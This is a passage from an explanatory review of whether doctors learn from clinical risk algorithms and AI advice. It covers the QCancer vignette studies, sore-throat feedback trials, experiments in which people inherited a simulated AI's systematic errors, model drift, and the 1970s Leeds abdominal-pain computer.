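GPs in the QCancer experiment could have moved closer to the algorithm's figures just by learning that these were usually lower than their own. They gave a higher risk than QCancer in 70% of their answers, a lower one in 23% and the same one in 7%. Taking one point off every estimate would have moved 70 answers in 100 one point closer to QCancer and the other 30 one point further away, for an average gain of 0.4 points. At that rate, taking off about 4 points would account for the whole 1.6-point fall in the gap between the GPs' estimates and QCancer's from the first session to the second. The reduction needed would be somewhat larger, because a GP who was only 2 points above QCancer would overshoot.

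People are poor judges of what they have learned, so the GPs' comments about their learning, which Kostopoulou and colleagues cite in support of covariation learning, are not conclusive evidence for it. In an experiment described in *Comparing different types of performance feedback* (1993), medical students practised on simulated patients with abdominal pain, and those who received feedback on their performance became more confident whether or not they had improved.

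GPs can lower their risk estimates overall without seeing any algorithm. *Impact of continuing medical education in cancer diagnosis on GP knowledge* compared 197 GPs who took a course on cancer diagnosis with 634 who did not. Each GP estimated the chance of cancer in patients they were referring urgently. The average estimate fell from 39.0% to 27.4% among GPs who took the course, and barely changed in the other group (39.6% to 38.8%). The fall may be partly because GPs who took the course began to refer patients at lower risk.

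The data and vignettes from the QCancer experiment are public, so someone could test the two explanations. Half of the GPs began with each set of vignettes, so every vignette has roughly 78 unaided estimates from GPs who had seen few of QCancer's figures and 78 from GPs who had seen more. Averaging each group's estimates would cancel out most of the scatter from individual inconsistency, and comparing the averages would show how the GPs' view of each patient had changed.

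If GPs had only lowered their estimates overall, their average estimate would be lower on the second day for nearly every vignette, including those where it had started below QCancer's. If they had learned QCancer's weights, their estimates would rise for patients whose main finding they had underrated and fall for those whose main finding they had overrated.

Estimating the weights themselves would be harder. The vignettes draw on nine symptoms and risk factors as well as age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking, and 20 patients are too few to separate the effects of so many findings precisely. An experiment designed for the purpose, like the one by Nurek and colleagues, would estimate them better. Reanalysing the data also could not show whether the algorithm caused the change, because the study had no control group.

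### How repeated correction could change a weight

Psychologists have a simple model of how people might learn weights from repeated examples. Each time a person's estimate is wrong, they adjust the weight of every finding the patient has by a fraction of the error. Applied to a doctor who sees an algorithm's output after making an estimate, the rule is:

new weight = old weight + rate × (algorithm's estimate − own estimate)

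The rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the doctor learns from each patient. The rule and the numbers below are only an illustration, since researchers did not measure this rate in the GP experiment.

Suppose the doctor and the algorithm weigh every finding the same except anaemia, which counts 2 points for the doctor and 12 for the algorithm. For a patient whose only unusual finding is anaemia, the doctor's estimate is 10 points below the algorithm's. At a learning rate of 0.2, the doctor closes a fifth of the gap with each such patient, so the doctor's weight for anaemia rises by 2 points to 4 after the first patient and by 1.6 to 5.6 after the second. It reaches 8.7 after five patients and about 10.9 after ten. The changes get smaller as the gap closes, so the doctor learns most from the first few patients.

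Doctors don't change the weight they give a finding if they never see it in a patient they use the algorithm for. If none of the ten patients had rectal bleeding, the doctor would judge rectal bleeding as before. A doctor who uses the calculator only for certain kinds of patient would therefore learn only the weights for those patients' findings, and researchers who tested the doctor on the same kinds of patient might overestimate how much the doctor had learned.

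The rule can also move a weight in the wrong direction. The doctor in the table began with a general level 13 points too high and gave the anaemic patient a risk of 17, against the algorithm's 14. Because this estimate was 3 points too high, the rule would reduce the weight of anaemia from 2 to 1.4, although the algorithm's weight is 12. The rule would also lower the general level, but anaemia would begin to gain weight only after that level had fallen far enough. A GP who usually overestimates risk might therefore need to see many patients before learning anything useful about individual findings.

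When two findings always occur together, a doctor can also learn to match the algorithm's numbers without learning its weights. Suppose the doctor's general level now matches the algorithm's 2, and every patient has both anaemia and weight loss. The doctor adds 2 for anaemia and 15 for weight loss and estimates 19, while the algorithm gives 22. The rule raises both weights equally until they reach 3.5 and 16.5, and the doctor then agrees with the algorithm about every patient. But for a patient with anaemia alone, the doctor estimates 5.5 and the algorithm gives 14.

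The rule would also gradually remove knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a GP adds 10 points when a patient who almost never complains comes in with a symptom. The algorithm has no record of how often people complain, so its estimate would start 10 points below the GP's. At a rate of 0.2, the GP's addition would fall to about 1 point after ten such patients, even if the GP had been right to add 10.

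Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, tested an error-correcting rule of this kind in three experiments where people learned to diagnose hypothetical patients from their symptoms. The rule predicts that when one disease is much more common than another, people will give too much weight to the symptom that best indicates the rare one. People did this in two of the experiments, and rival theories had not predicted it. This is good evidence that the rule describes how people learn from correct diagnoses, but the participants were not clinicians with settled habits.

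Clinicians probably learn more slowly than the doctors in these examples. A doctor with a learning rate of 0.2 would close 89% of the gap on anaemia in ten patients, but the average gap between GPs and QCancer shrank by about 9% between the two sessions. The vignettes mixed many findings, so GPs had fewer chances to learn about each one. Part of the gap also came from GPs' inconsistency, which a change in weights would not remove. Even so, the comparison suggests that each new figure did little to change how GPs judged the next patient.

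### Learning from probabilities and learning from outcomes

An algorithm can teach faster than experience because it gives a figure for every patient immediately. If a doctor sees 25 patients who each have a 4% risk of cancer, there is a 36% chance that none of them has it. If the risk were 8%, that chance would still be 12%. After following all 25, the doctor would often be unable to tell the two risks apart, whereas the algorithm shows "4%" for the first patient. This helps only if the figure is right, because a doctor can learn a wrong one just as quickly.

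Feedback on patients' outcomes is often incomplete as well as slow. According to the Brunswik Society report, most doctors are unlikely to find out fully what happened to their patients, and the feedback they do get is seldom a clear yes or no, except when a patient has died.

Clinicians may also learn differently from a number than from a yes or no. At the Leeds meeting, the psychologist Peter Juslin described experiments in which people learned to tell dangerous bugs from harmless ones. People told only whether each bug was dangerous tended to judge new bugs by their similarity to ones they remembered, while people given a value on a scale were more inclined to work out a rule. A risk algorithm gives feedback on a scale, so by this evidence it should encourage clinicians to learn weights more than seeing patients' outcomes does. But Juslin also found that people relied more on remembered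 examples when the test resembled the training, and a doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients with an algorithm is in much the same position.

The experiment closest to learning from an algorithm is Tape, Kripal and Wigton's *Comparing Methods of Learning Clinical Prediction from Case Simulations* (1992). Sixty medical students learned to predict the risk of death from heart disease using five risk factors, each present or absent. They judged 40 cases from patient records, practised on 173 simulated cases and then judged another 40 from records. During practice, one group saw the correct probability for each case. Another saw cognitive feedback, which compared the correct weights with the weights the student had been using. A third group received both and a fourth received neither.

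Students who saw the correct probabilities became much better at matching the overall death rate and at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. To distinguish patients better, they must have learned something about the risk factors or how to combine them, because lowering every estimate by the same amount would have left the patients in the same order. Students who saw only the weights did no better than those who received no feedback.

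This result differed from earlier research, which found that people needed feedback on the weights to master this kind of task. Tape and colleagues suggest that correct probabilities work best when people already know how to combine the findings and the relationships are simple, while weights help more when the relationships are complex. The relationships in QCancer are more complex than those in a task with five present-or-absent factors, and the GPs saw only 23 figures, including practice, while the students saw 173.

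People find it especially hard to learn that the importance of one finding depends on another, as in QCancer, where weights multiply. At the Leeds meeting, the psychologist Pieter Koele reported an experiment in which ten people saw the outcome of each of 90 cases, and only one learned a fairly simple relationship of this kind. An algorithm's users might do better, because they see probabilities rather than outcomes.

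Petra Denig told the Leeds meeting about several trials in which doctors received feedback on their own treatment decisions, with mixed effects on their prescribing. In the Netherlands, doctors prescribed better for asthma after seeing outcomes, the weights they gave to the evidence, and information about the task itself. In Norway and Sweden, the asthma programme left out the information about the task, and its effects were relatively negative. But feedback on outcomes and weights was enough to improve prescribing for urinary infections in both countries.

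### Sore throats: better estimates, same prescriptions

The best-known attempts to correct doctors' estimates concern sore throats. Streptococcal bacteria cause a minority of sore throats. Antibiotics can treat these infections and a throat culture can identify them, but doctors have to estimate the chance of a streptococcal infection before the result comes back.

*Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990) reports on 11 experienced physicians at student health services. They attended a one-hour lecture and three computer sessions with feedback on how they weighted the evidence, then received monthly reports of how many throat cultures were positive. Afterwards, they were better at predicting positive cultures in simulated patients. In *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Poses (1992) tested a similar programme, in which a computer taught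 14 experienced physicians a rule for calculating the probability of infection, and called it promising. Because the physicians received all the parts together, these studies cannot separate the effect of the training on weights from that of the monthly reports, which alone could have lowered the physicians' estimates.

According to the grant record on Grantome, a database of funded projects, the researchers planned to measure both the accuracy of physicians' estimates and how physicians reached them, in real patients with sore throats or suspected blood clots in the lung.

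Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, compared treatment by physicians at a Pennsylvania student health service, who had taken the programme, with treatment by physicians in Nebraska, who had heard a standard lecture. The Pennsylvania physicians overestimated the chance of infection much less after the programme. If they had been prescribing antibiotics because they thought infection was likely, they should then have prescribed fewer. They prescribed them to 90 of 225 patients (40%) after the programme, compared with 100 of 290 (34.5%) before. The rise is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a fall. The physicians also based their prescribing on much the same findings as before.

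The physicians had corrected their risk estimates, but their treatment decisions still depended on the same findings in the same way. They may have learned to lower their estimates overall while weighing the findings as before, or they may have learned new weights for estimating risk but continued to prescribe out of habit. The analysis was retrospective and compared only two sites, so it can't show which explanation is right.

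The GPs in the QCancer experiment also changed their estimates more readily than their decisions. When a GP revised an estimate by 10 points, their inclination to refer moved by an average of 0.16 on a five-point scale. Their odds of changing that inclination were about three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low figure from the algorithm "doesn't really influence if I change my answers".

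Doctors' willingness to act may be a stable trait. In a 2025 article by Kostopoulou and colleagues, 165 GPs judged vignettes of possible bowel cancer and, about a year apart, of possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. GPs who readily referred patients for one cancer usually did so for the other, but their ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients for one cancer did not predict their ability to do so for the other. An algorithm that corrects a GP's estimates may therefore leave their referral threshold unchanged.

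Doctors may learn even less from an algorithm in ordinary practice, where nobody organises the teaching. *Effect on Antibiotic Prescribing of Repeated Clinical Prompts* describes a trial, begun in 1998, in which researchers repeatedly prompted family physicians in Ontario to use a score that estimates the chance of a streptococcal infection. The researchers hoped that the physicians would learn the score's approach. The prompts did not reduce antibiotic prescribing. However, 41% of the physicians who had agreed to take part dropped out, leaving the two groups unevenly matched, and prescribing only indirectly measures what the rest learned.

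### A cue that students took from a neural network

Researchers can sometimes work out what an image-reading algorithm responds to and teach it to people. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues did this in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) with a neural network that sorts images of pigmented skin marks into seven types. Their heat maps showed which parts of an image contributed most to the network's answer. When the network identified an actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun exposure that can turn into cancer, it relied more on the surrounding skin than it did for other types.

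The researchers' explanation was that sunlight damages the surrounding skin too. People tend to look at the mark and miss this clue. To test whether people could learn to use it, the researchers gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute introduction to reading such images and asked them to diagnose 25. A lecturer then told the students to look for sun damage around the mark, and they diagnosed the same images again. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

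The students didn't lose accuracy on the other marks overall, so they probably didn't raise that score just by choosing actinic keratosis more often for everything. Correct diagnoses across all 25 images rose by 3.7 percentage points, and an improvement of 14.8 points on the six images of actinic keratoses alone would account for about 3.6 of those points.

The students saw the same images twice within one class, and Tschandl and colleagues do not describe a group that repeated the test without the extra advice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time. The students also had no previous training in detecting skin cancer, so they had no old habits to overcome.

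The experiment shows that people can use a network's cue once someone has identified it and put it into words, but not that they would learn the cue from the network's answers. The students never saw those answers, and dermatologists who saw them would have to notice for themselves that the network was more likely to classify a lesion as actinic keratosis when the surrounding skin was damaged.

### Does advice change what clinicians look for?

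Regression on vignettes assumes that all clinicians start with the same findings. In a real consultation, clinicians choose what to ask and have to recognise the signs themselves, and the algorithm's advice could influence both.

LeBlanc (2000) asked people to identify clinical signs in photographs of patients and in electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Some first saw a correct diagnosis and others saw a different one. The suggested diagnosis changed which signs they reported and how they interpreted ambiguous ones. Making the suggestion less credible strongly affected their final diagnosis but had relatively little effect on the signs they reported. A clinician might therefore reject an algorithm's conclusion and still interpret the patient's signs differently because of it.

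Advice seems to have less effect on how much information physicians seek. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes a trial in which 248 family physicians worked through patient cases, some with a list of possible diagnoses at the start and some without. Physicians asked for an average of 4.37 pieces of information with the suggestions and 4.16 without them, a small difference compared with the variation among physicians. They changed their initial diagnosis in 15% of cases with suggestions and 19% without. These averages don't show whether the suggestions changed which information physicians asked for.

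Advice can also prompt doctors to think again. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians also received advice from an AI model, which was often poor for such cases. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better.

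Seven of the 158 physicians who wrote comments said that the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case. These comments are the most direct evidence here that advice affects reasoning, but they come from few people and concern the patient they were treating at the time, not their unaided decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues did not set out to test whether anyone would approach a later patient differently.

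Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, recommend that trials of risk predictors assign whole practices or individual doctors, rather than patients, to use the predictor, partly because a doctor who sees its output for some patients may apply what they learn to the others. In their own trial in Utrecht, 79 anaesthetists treated more than 12,000 surgical patients over two years. One group saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting on screen throughout the operation, and the other never did. Each doctor treated about 150 patients on average, close to the number of practice cases that taught Tape's students. If both groups had then estimated the risk for the same vignettes without the predictor, comparing their weights would have shown whether two years of exposure had changed how the anaesthetists weighed the findings.

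## What do clinicians learn when the algorithm is wrong?

People who repeatedly use an algorithm can learn its mistakes. In several experiments, people who had used an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of case kept making the same mistake after they stopped using it. Most participants were students or online volunteers working for a few minutes, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in a clinic. The effect matters to clinicians because an accurate algorithm can become inaccurate when the patients change.

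### An AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule, so that a preference for one colour could not explain the results. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

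The samples ranged from 80% dark cells to 20%. Some participants saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, which they believed came from an AI but the researchers had written. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples. The other ten had 40% dark cells and were negative, but were always labelled positive. People working without the labels rarely got these ten wrong, so anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

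In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's advice misclassified about two of these ten samples, while those without it misclassified fewer than one. The students with the AI were relying on bad advice while it was on the screen.

In the second experiment, about half of 199 online volunteers classified 60 samples with the AI and the rest without it, and then both groups classified 25 more without it. In the first phase, the AI users misclassified 35% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for the others. After the AI was removed, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5%. Their errors had increased while they were using the AI, which suggests that they checked the samples less as they got used to it, although 58% of them reported noticing that it made mistakes.

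In the third experiment, 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the screen showed whether it was on. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% afterwards, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Those who began alone misclassified 7%, then 37% once the AI was on, so 40 samples of successful practice on their own had not protected them.

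In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test with a group that never saw the AI's labels. This time the AI was wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. The table gives the results for participants who received no warning about AI errors.

| Experiment | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal | Errors by people who had not used it |
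|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In each case, the users' error rate after removal was at least three times that of people who had not used the AI.

These averages don't show how much participants differed. In the third 2023 experiment, individual error rates after the AI was removed had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 38 percentage points. It would have been about 15 points if every participant had been equally likely to make the mistake, so some people must have kept making the AI's mistake on most of the critical samples while others made it rarely or never.

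### A slow return to looking, or a learned rule?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors participants made after the AI was removed. Participants may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to go back to doing the task themselves, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The first problem would wear off with a little practice, but a learned rule could stay with a clinician who had no reason to doubt it.

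To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers included samples in the unassisted phase that were exactly half dark and half light. These had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled one. In the second experiment, former AI users put 58% of them in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the critical samples, compared with 43% for people who had not used it. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign of learning, since people who were merely inattentive would have no reason to favour that category. They also point out that errors caused by a slow return to the task should have declined over the unassisted phase. Errors did not decline in the third experiment, but they fell from 35% to 18% in the second, so a slow return to the task may explain some of the errors there.

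A lower threshold for calling a sample positive could explain most of this. Suppose a participant should call a sample positive when more than 50% of its cells are dark, but starts doing so at 35%. They will misclassify samples with 40% dark cells and call evenly split samples positive. They should also occasionally misclassify samples with 30% dark cells, which are now close to the threshold, while samples with 60% are further from it and should become easier. The third experiment found small differences in both of these directions. In their unassisted phase, former users misclassified 5% of samples with 30% dark cells and 1% of those with 60%, while people who had not yet used the AI misclassified 0% and 4%. Vicente and Matute did not test these differences, which are based on few errors.

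Medical students showed the same pattern. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave some students a simulated AI with a systematic error and gave a control group no help. Both groups then classified new samples alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for the 86 students. Those who had used the AI later misclassified 26% of the samples it had been wrong about, compared with 1% in the control group. They gave the biased answer for 76% of the ambiguous samples, compared with 39%. On all other samples they made almost no errors, compared with about 2% in the control group.

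Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a student whose decision threshold had shifted would produce both results. They are also cautious about the published significance tests, which treated each student's many answers as if they came from different people. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap between 26% and 1% is so wide. A clinic that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss such a change, since the students became a little better at most samples and much worse at one kind.

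### Consistent errors teach more than scattered ones

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a design closer to the GP experiment with QCancer, because participants gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. In one task, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage was moving to the right. They did 30 rounds alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms, whose order varied. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and the third made equally large errors but in both directions.

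After rounds with the overestimating algorithm, people's own estimates were too high by 2.7 points on average, up from 0.6 at the start. They had moved about 8% of the way towards the algorithm's error, close to the 9% of the gap with QCancer that GPs closed between sessions. The algorithm with scattered errors did not detectably shift estimates in either direction. The accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

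In follow-up experiments, two groups of 50 people each used only one algorithm for five blocks of rounds. Those with the overestimating algorithm became more biased with each block, and those with the accurate one became more accurate. In the main experiment, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore fail to notice how much a biased algorithm influences them. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether these changes lasted.

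These results help explain why other learners seem not to pick up an AI's mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), 80 novices diagnosed 15 cancer cases with an AI and then 15 without it. They disagreed with the AI far more often when it was wrong than when it was right (an average divergence of 0.76 against 0.14), and in the unaided cases they were slightly better calibrated than novices who had practised alone. If the AI's errors were scattered across cases, the novices had no wrong rule to learn. They may still pick up the errors of an algorithm that is always wrong about the same type of patient.

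### Would clinicians learn the same mistakes?

The 2025 experiment with medical students is the closest test so far. Researchers do not yet seem to have given practising clinicians a faulty model, taken it away and then measured their judgement, so conclusions about clinicians have to be drawn from separate pieces of evidence.

Clinicians do follow wrong advice while they can see it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The drop was much smaller in *Measuring Human Resilience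 to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), where misleading AI advice reduced accuracy in a professional dermatology task from 51% to 44%. Neither experiment tested participants after the AI was removed.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors unlearn a false lesson from an AI when they see what happens to their patients. They recruited 105 physicians online and showed each one 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were false, as 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

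The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

Physicians who followed the labels made them look correct. With those treatment rates, an average physician saw about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the 30 "weakly sensitive" ones, because more of the first group received an effective drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. The same problem arises in practice wherever an algorithm's output affects who gets a test or treatment.

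In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. The two groups now had the same number of recoveries, but physicians had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw about 16 of them recover after the drug, compared with about 8 of the others.

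Vinas and colleagues kept the AI's labels on screen throughout and had no group without them. They measured a failure to learn from outcomes, but did not test whether a habit persists after the AI is removed. The disease and the drug were fictitious, and a physician who knows nothing about either may reasonably trust the label. Vinas and colleagues accept this for the treatment decisions, but argue that the physicians' final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries.

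Other features of the tissue experiments make it hard to predict what would happen in a clinic:

- Participants had learned the correct rule a few minutes earlier. A radiologist has years of training, which a faulty algorithm should find harder to displace.
- The samples had a visible right answer. A clinician estimating a patient's risk usually has none, so the algorithm's mistakes are harder to spot.
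- The AI's answer was the exact opposite of the truth on every critical sample. A risk predictor is more likely to give 8% where the true figure is 4%, an error which no single patient can expose.
- Researchers measured the effect within minutes, and the sessions were short. Clinicians would have months in which to learn the error, and also months in which to forget it after the algorithm had gone.

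The first point suggests that clinicians would be more resistant than the volunteers, while the second and third suggest they would be less resistant. The experiments give good evidence that people can learn an algorithm's systematic errors, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much practising clinicians would learn.

### How a sound algorithm becomes a bad teacher

Clinics would not knowingly install an AI like the one in the tissue experiments. Clinicians are more likely to learn false lessons from an algorithm that was accurate for the patients its developers studied but is wrong for the patients they see now.

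The simplest cause of error is a change of population. Suppose a specialist hospital builds a model to predict whether a swollen kidney is obstructed, and 200 in every 1,000 children referred there with swelling have an obstruction. A local clinic then adopts the model, but only 100 in every 1,000 of its children with swelling have one. In both places, severe swelling appears in 60% of obstructed kidneys and 20% of the others.

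| Per 1,000 children | Hospital that built the model | Clinic that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed | 200 | 100 |
| Obstructed, with severe swelling | 120 | 60 |
| Not obstructed, with severe swelling | 160 | 180 |
| Risk if swelling is severe | 120 / 280 = 43% | 60 / 240 = 25% |
| Risk if swelling is not severe | 80 / 720 = 11% | 40 / 760 = 5% |

The model gives a child with severe swelling a 43% risk of obstruction, which is right at the hospital but much too high at the clinic, where the risk is 25%. If a clinic doctor starts with an accurate estimate and closes 9% of the remaining gap to the model's figure with every ten of these children, as GPs did over their first ten vignettes, the doctor's estimate passes 30% after about 40 of them. If the clinic orders an invasive scan when the risk reaches 30%, the doctor will then order one for every child with severe swelling. That is 240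 scans per 1,000 children, 180 of them for children with no obstruction.

The doctor has also learned correctly how much severe swelling raises the risk. It multiplies the odds of obstruction (the chance that a child has one divided by the chance that the child does not) by six in both places. The model therefore gives swelling the correct weight, but its estimates are too high for the clinic's children. It still ranks them by risk as well as it ranks the hospital's, so testing its discrimination would not reveal the error. The odds that any child has an obstruction are 0.25 at the hospital and 0.11 at the clinic, a ratio of 2.25. The developers could correct the model by dividing its odds by 2.25, which turns 43% into 25%. Correcting the doctor's judgement through patients' outcomes would take much longer, because chance can hide the difference between two risks in a small group of patients.

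A model can also become inaccurate without being moved to a new setting. This is called model drift, and it happens when the patients, the disease or the way staff record findings changes after the developers have fitted the model. If prevention halved the rate of a disease, doctors using an old model would be in the same position as those at the clinic. Doctors can also learn to underestimate risk from a model that has drifted. For example, the older QCancer equations now give figures that are too low for most cancers, so a GP who had fully adopted them would tend to miss cases.

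Developers can correct a drifting model overnight by refitting it, but the tissue experiments suggest that some doctors who learned from the old version would keep making its errors for at least a while. During that time, they would disagree with the new version where it had corrected those errors.

A third source of false lessons is a subgroup that the algorithm misjudges. The AI in the tissue experiments was right about 83% of samples overall but 0% of one kind. High overall accuracy helps an algorithm earn trust, which makes its bad advice persuasive. Vicente and Matute explain that developers usually train medical models on records of past clinical decisions, so if doctors have consistently misdiagnosed patients with certain features, the model reproduces the misdiagnosis. For example, if doctors have often failed to recognise heart attacks in women, a model trained on their records will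 underestimate women's risk, and doctors who learn from it will become more confident in the same mistake.

### When the mistake returns to the data

The doctors' new diagnoses then enter the records, and developers may train the next model on them. Glickman and Sharot reproduced one round of this process. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people judged 53% to be. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

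Fifty new people then judged 300 groups of faces, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. Their own answers were "sad" about half the time before they worked with the network, 51% of the time in the first block with it, and 61% in the last. When people instead saw answers from others who had learned from the original group, their judgements did not shift.

The network had exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, with 3% of them switched to "sad", it reproduced a bias of exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it classified every face as "sad". Because nothing in the faces predicted the answer, always choosing the more common one gave the highest accuracy.

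A risk predictor that displays a probability should be less prone to this exaggeration. Given the same random answers, it could show 53% for every group of faces, repeating the bias without enlarging it. An algorithm that turns its probability into an alert or a category has to give one answer, as the network did. Clinical records contain many inconsistent judgements, so a clinician who sees only the alert may learn a stronger version of a bias that began with other clinicians.

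## Did doctors keep their gains when early diagnostic computers were withdrawn?

In two studies from the 1970s, doctors' results improved while they used a computer system from Leeds that diagnosed acute abdominal pain, then worsened again after it was withdrawn. These doctors were treating real patients and had the system for months, whereas volunteers in the tissue experiments had the AI for only a few minutes. Later trials suggest that much of the improvement came from the paper form that went with the computer, and from doctors hearing how their patients had fared.

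### How the Leeds system made a diagnosis

Acute abdominal pain is new pain that has lasted a week or less. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues report in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006) that about half of hospital patients with it have non-specific pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause. Another quarter have appendicitis. If doctors wait too long, an inflamed appendix may perforate, and 1.7% of patients with a perforated appendix die, compared with 0.3% of other patients with appendicitis. If doctors operate whenever they are in doubt, many patients have surgery they don't need.

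Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built the system around a structured form. Hasman describes how it worked in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. The doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on the form, and at first a research assistant typed in the answers. The computer then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven conditions, including non-specific pain. The researchers had already dropped the questions that doctors interpreted very differently and written exact definitions for the rest.

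The calculation starts with how common each condition is and multiplies that by how often patients with the condition have each finding. The table shows this for two findings. Its first row is close to the mix of patients on British surgical wards, and the other percentages are only illustrative.

| Per 1,000 patients | Non-specific pain | Appendicitis | Other conditions | Probability of appendicitis |
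|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 260 | 240 | 26% |
| With pain low on the right side | 100 (20%) | 195 (75%) | 24 (10%) | 195 / 319 = 61% |
| Who also have tense muscles there | 10 (10%) | 117 (60%) | 6 (25%) | 117 / 133 = 88% |

The multiplication is correct only if the findings are unrelated among patients with the same condition. Pain and tense muscles in the same place tend to occur together, so the rule partly counts the same evidence twice and gives probabilities that are too extreme.

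The computer also needs figures for how often each finding occurs in each condition. The researchers took these from the records of 600 patients, but they also tried asking doctors for them. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) describes how the system diagnosed 472 patients twice, once with the figures from records and once with estimates from six clinicians. With the figures from records, it did significantly better than unaided doctors. With the estimates, it did much worse, because the clinicians had little idea of the true probabilities. Doctors therefore had a good deal to gain from learning the computer's figures.

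### Better with the computer, worse again without it

In 1974 de Dombal and colleagues reported that the computer correctly diagnosed 91.5% of 552 patients, compared with 81.2% for the senior clinician. During the trial, the share of patients with appendicitis whose appendix had perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, but it rose back towards its old level after the trial closed.

Better diagnosis alone probably can't explain a fall that large. Some appendices perforate because the patient or the GP waits too long, which a hospital computer can't prevent. The starting figure was also unusually high compared with the average of about 24% at which hospitals that adopted the system later began. Part of the fall may therefore reflect chance or a different mix of patients. But to explain the return as well, the mix would have had to change when the trial began and again when it ended.

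In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) gave a simpler version of the system to staff who had never used the original. Over the first five months, the accuracy of the doctors' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84%, but it fell back towards the earlier level when the computer feedback stopped. Because these diagnoses were unaided, the doctors can't have improved just by copying the computer's answer for each patient.

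Liu and colleagues call this a switchback design, in which researchers introduce something, take it away and see whether performance returns to where it was. It is a good way to rule out gradual changes, because doctors who had improved only by gaining experience would not have got worse when the feedback stopped. It works less well if the staff change. British junior doctors typically moved to a new post every six months, and if new ones arrived around the time the feedback ended, accuracy would have fallen even if no one had forgotten anything.

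Liu and colleagues left Wilson's study out of their review of the tools' effects because they accepted only trials that allocated patients or doctors at random or nearly so. A second report from Wilson's group in 1977 appears to include the same data, so it doesn't count as an independent repetition.

Even if the reversion was real, it doesn't show what the doctors had gained. To use the computer, a doctor had to ask every question on the form and examine the patient fully. Doctors in these studies also committed to a diagnosis that someone later checked. Each step could improve a doctor's accuracy even if the computer calculated nothing. Hasman reports that the doctors seemed to diagnose better just from using the form, probably because they collected more of the relevant facts.

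### Separating the form from the predictions

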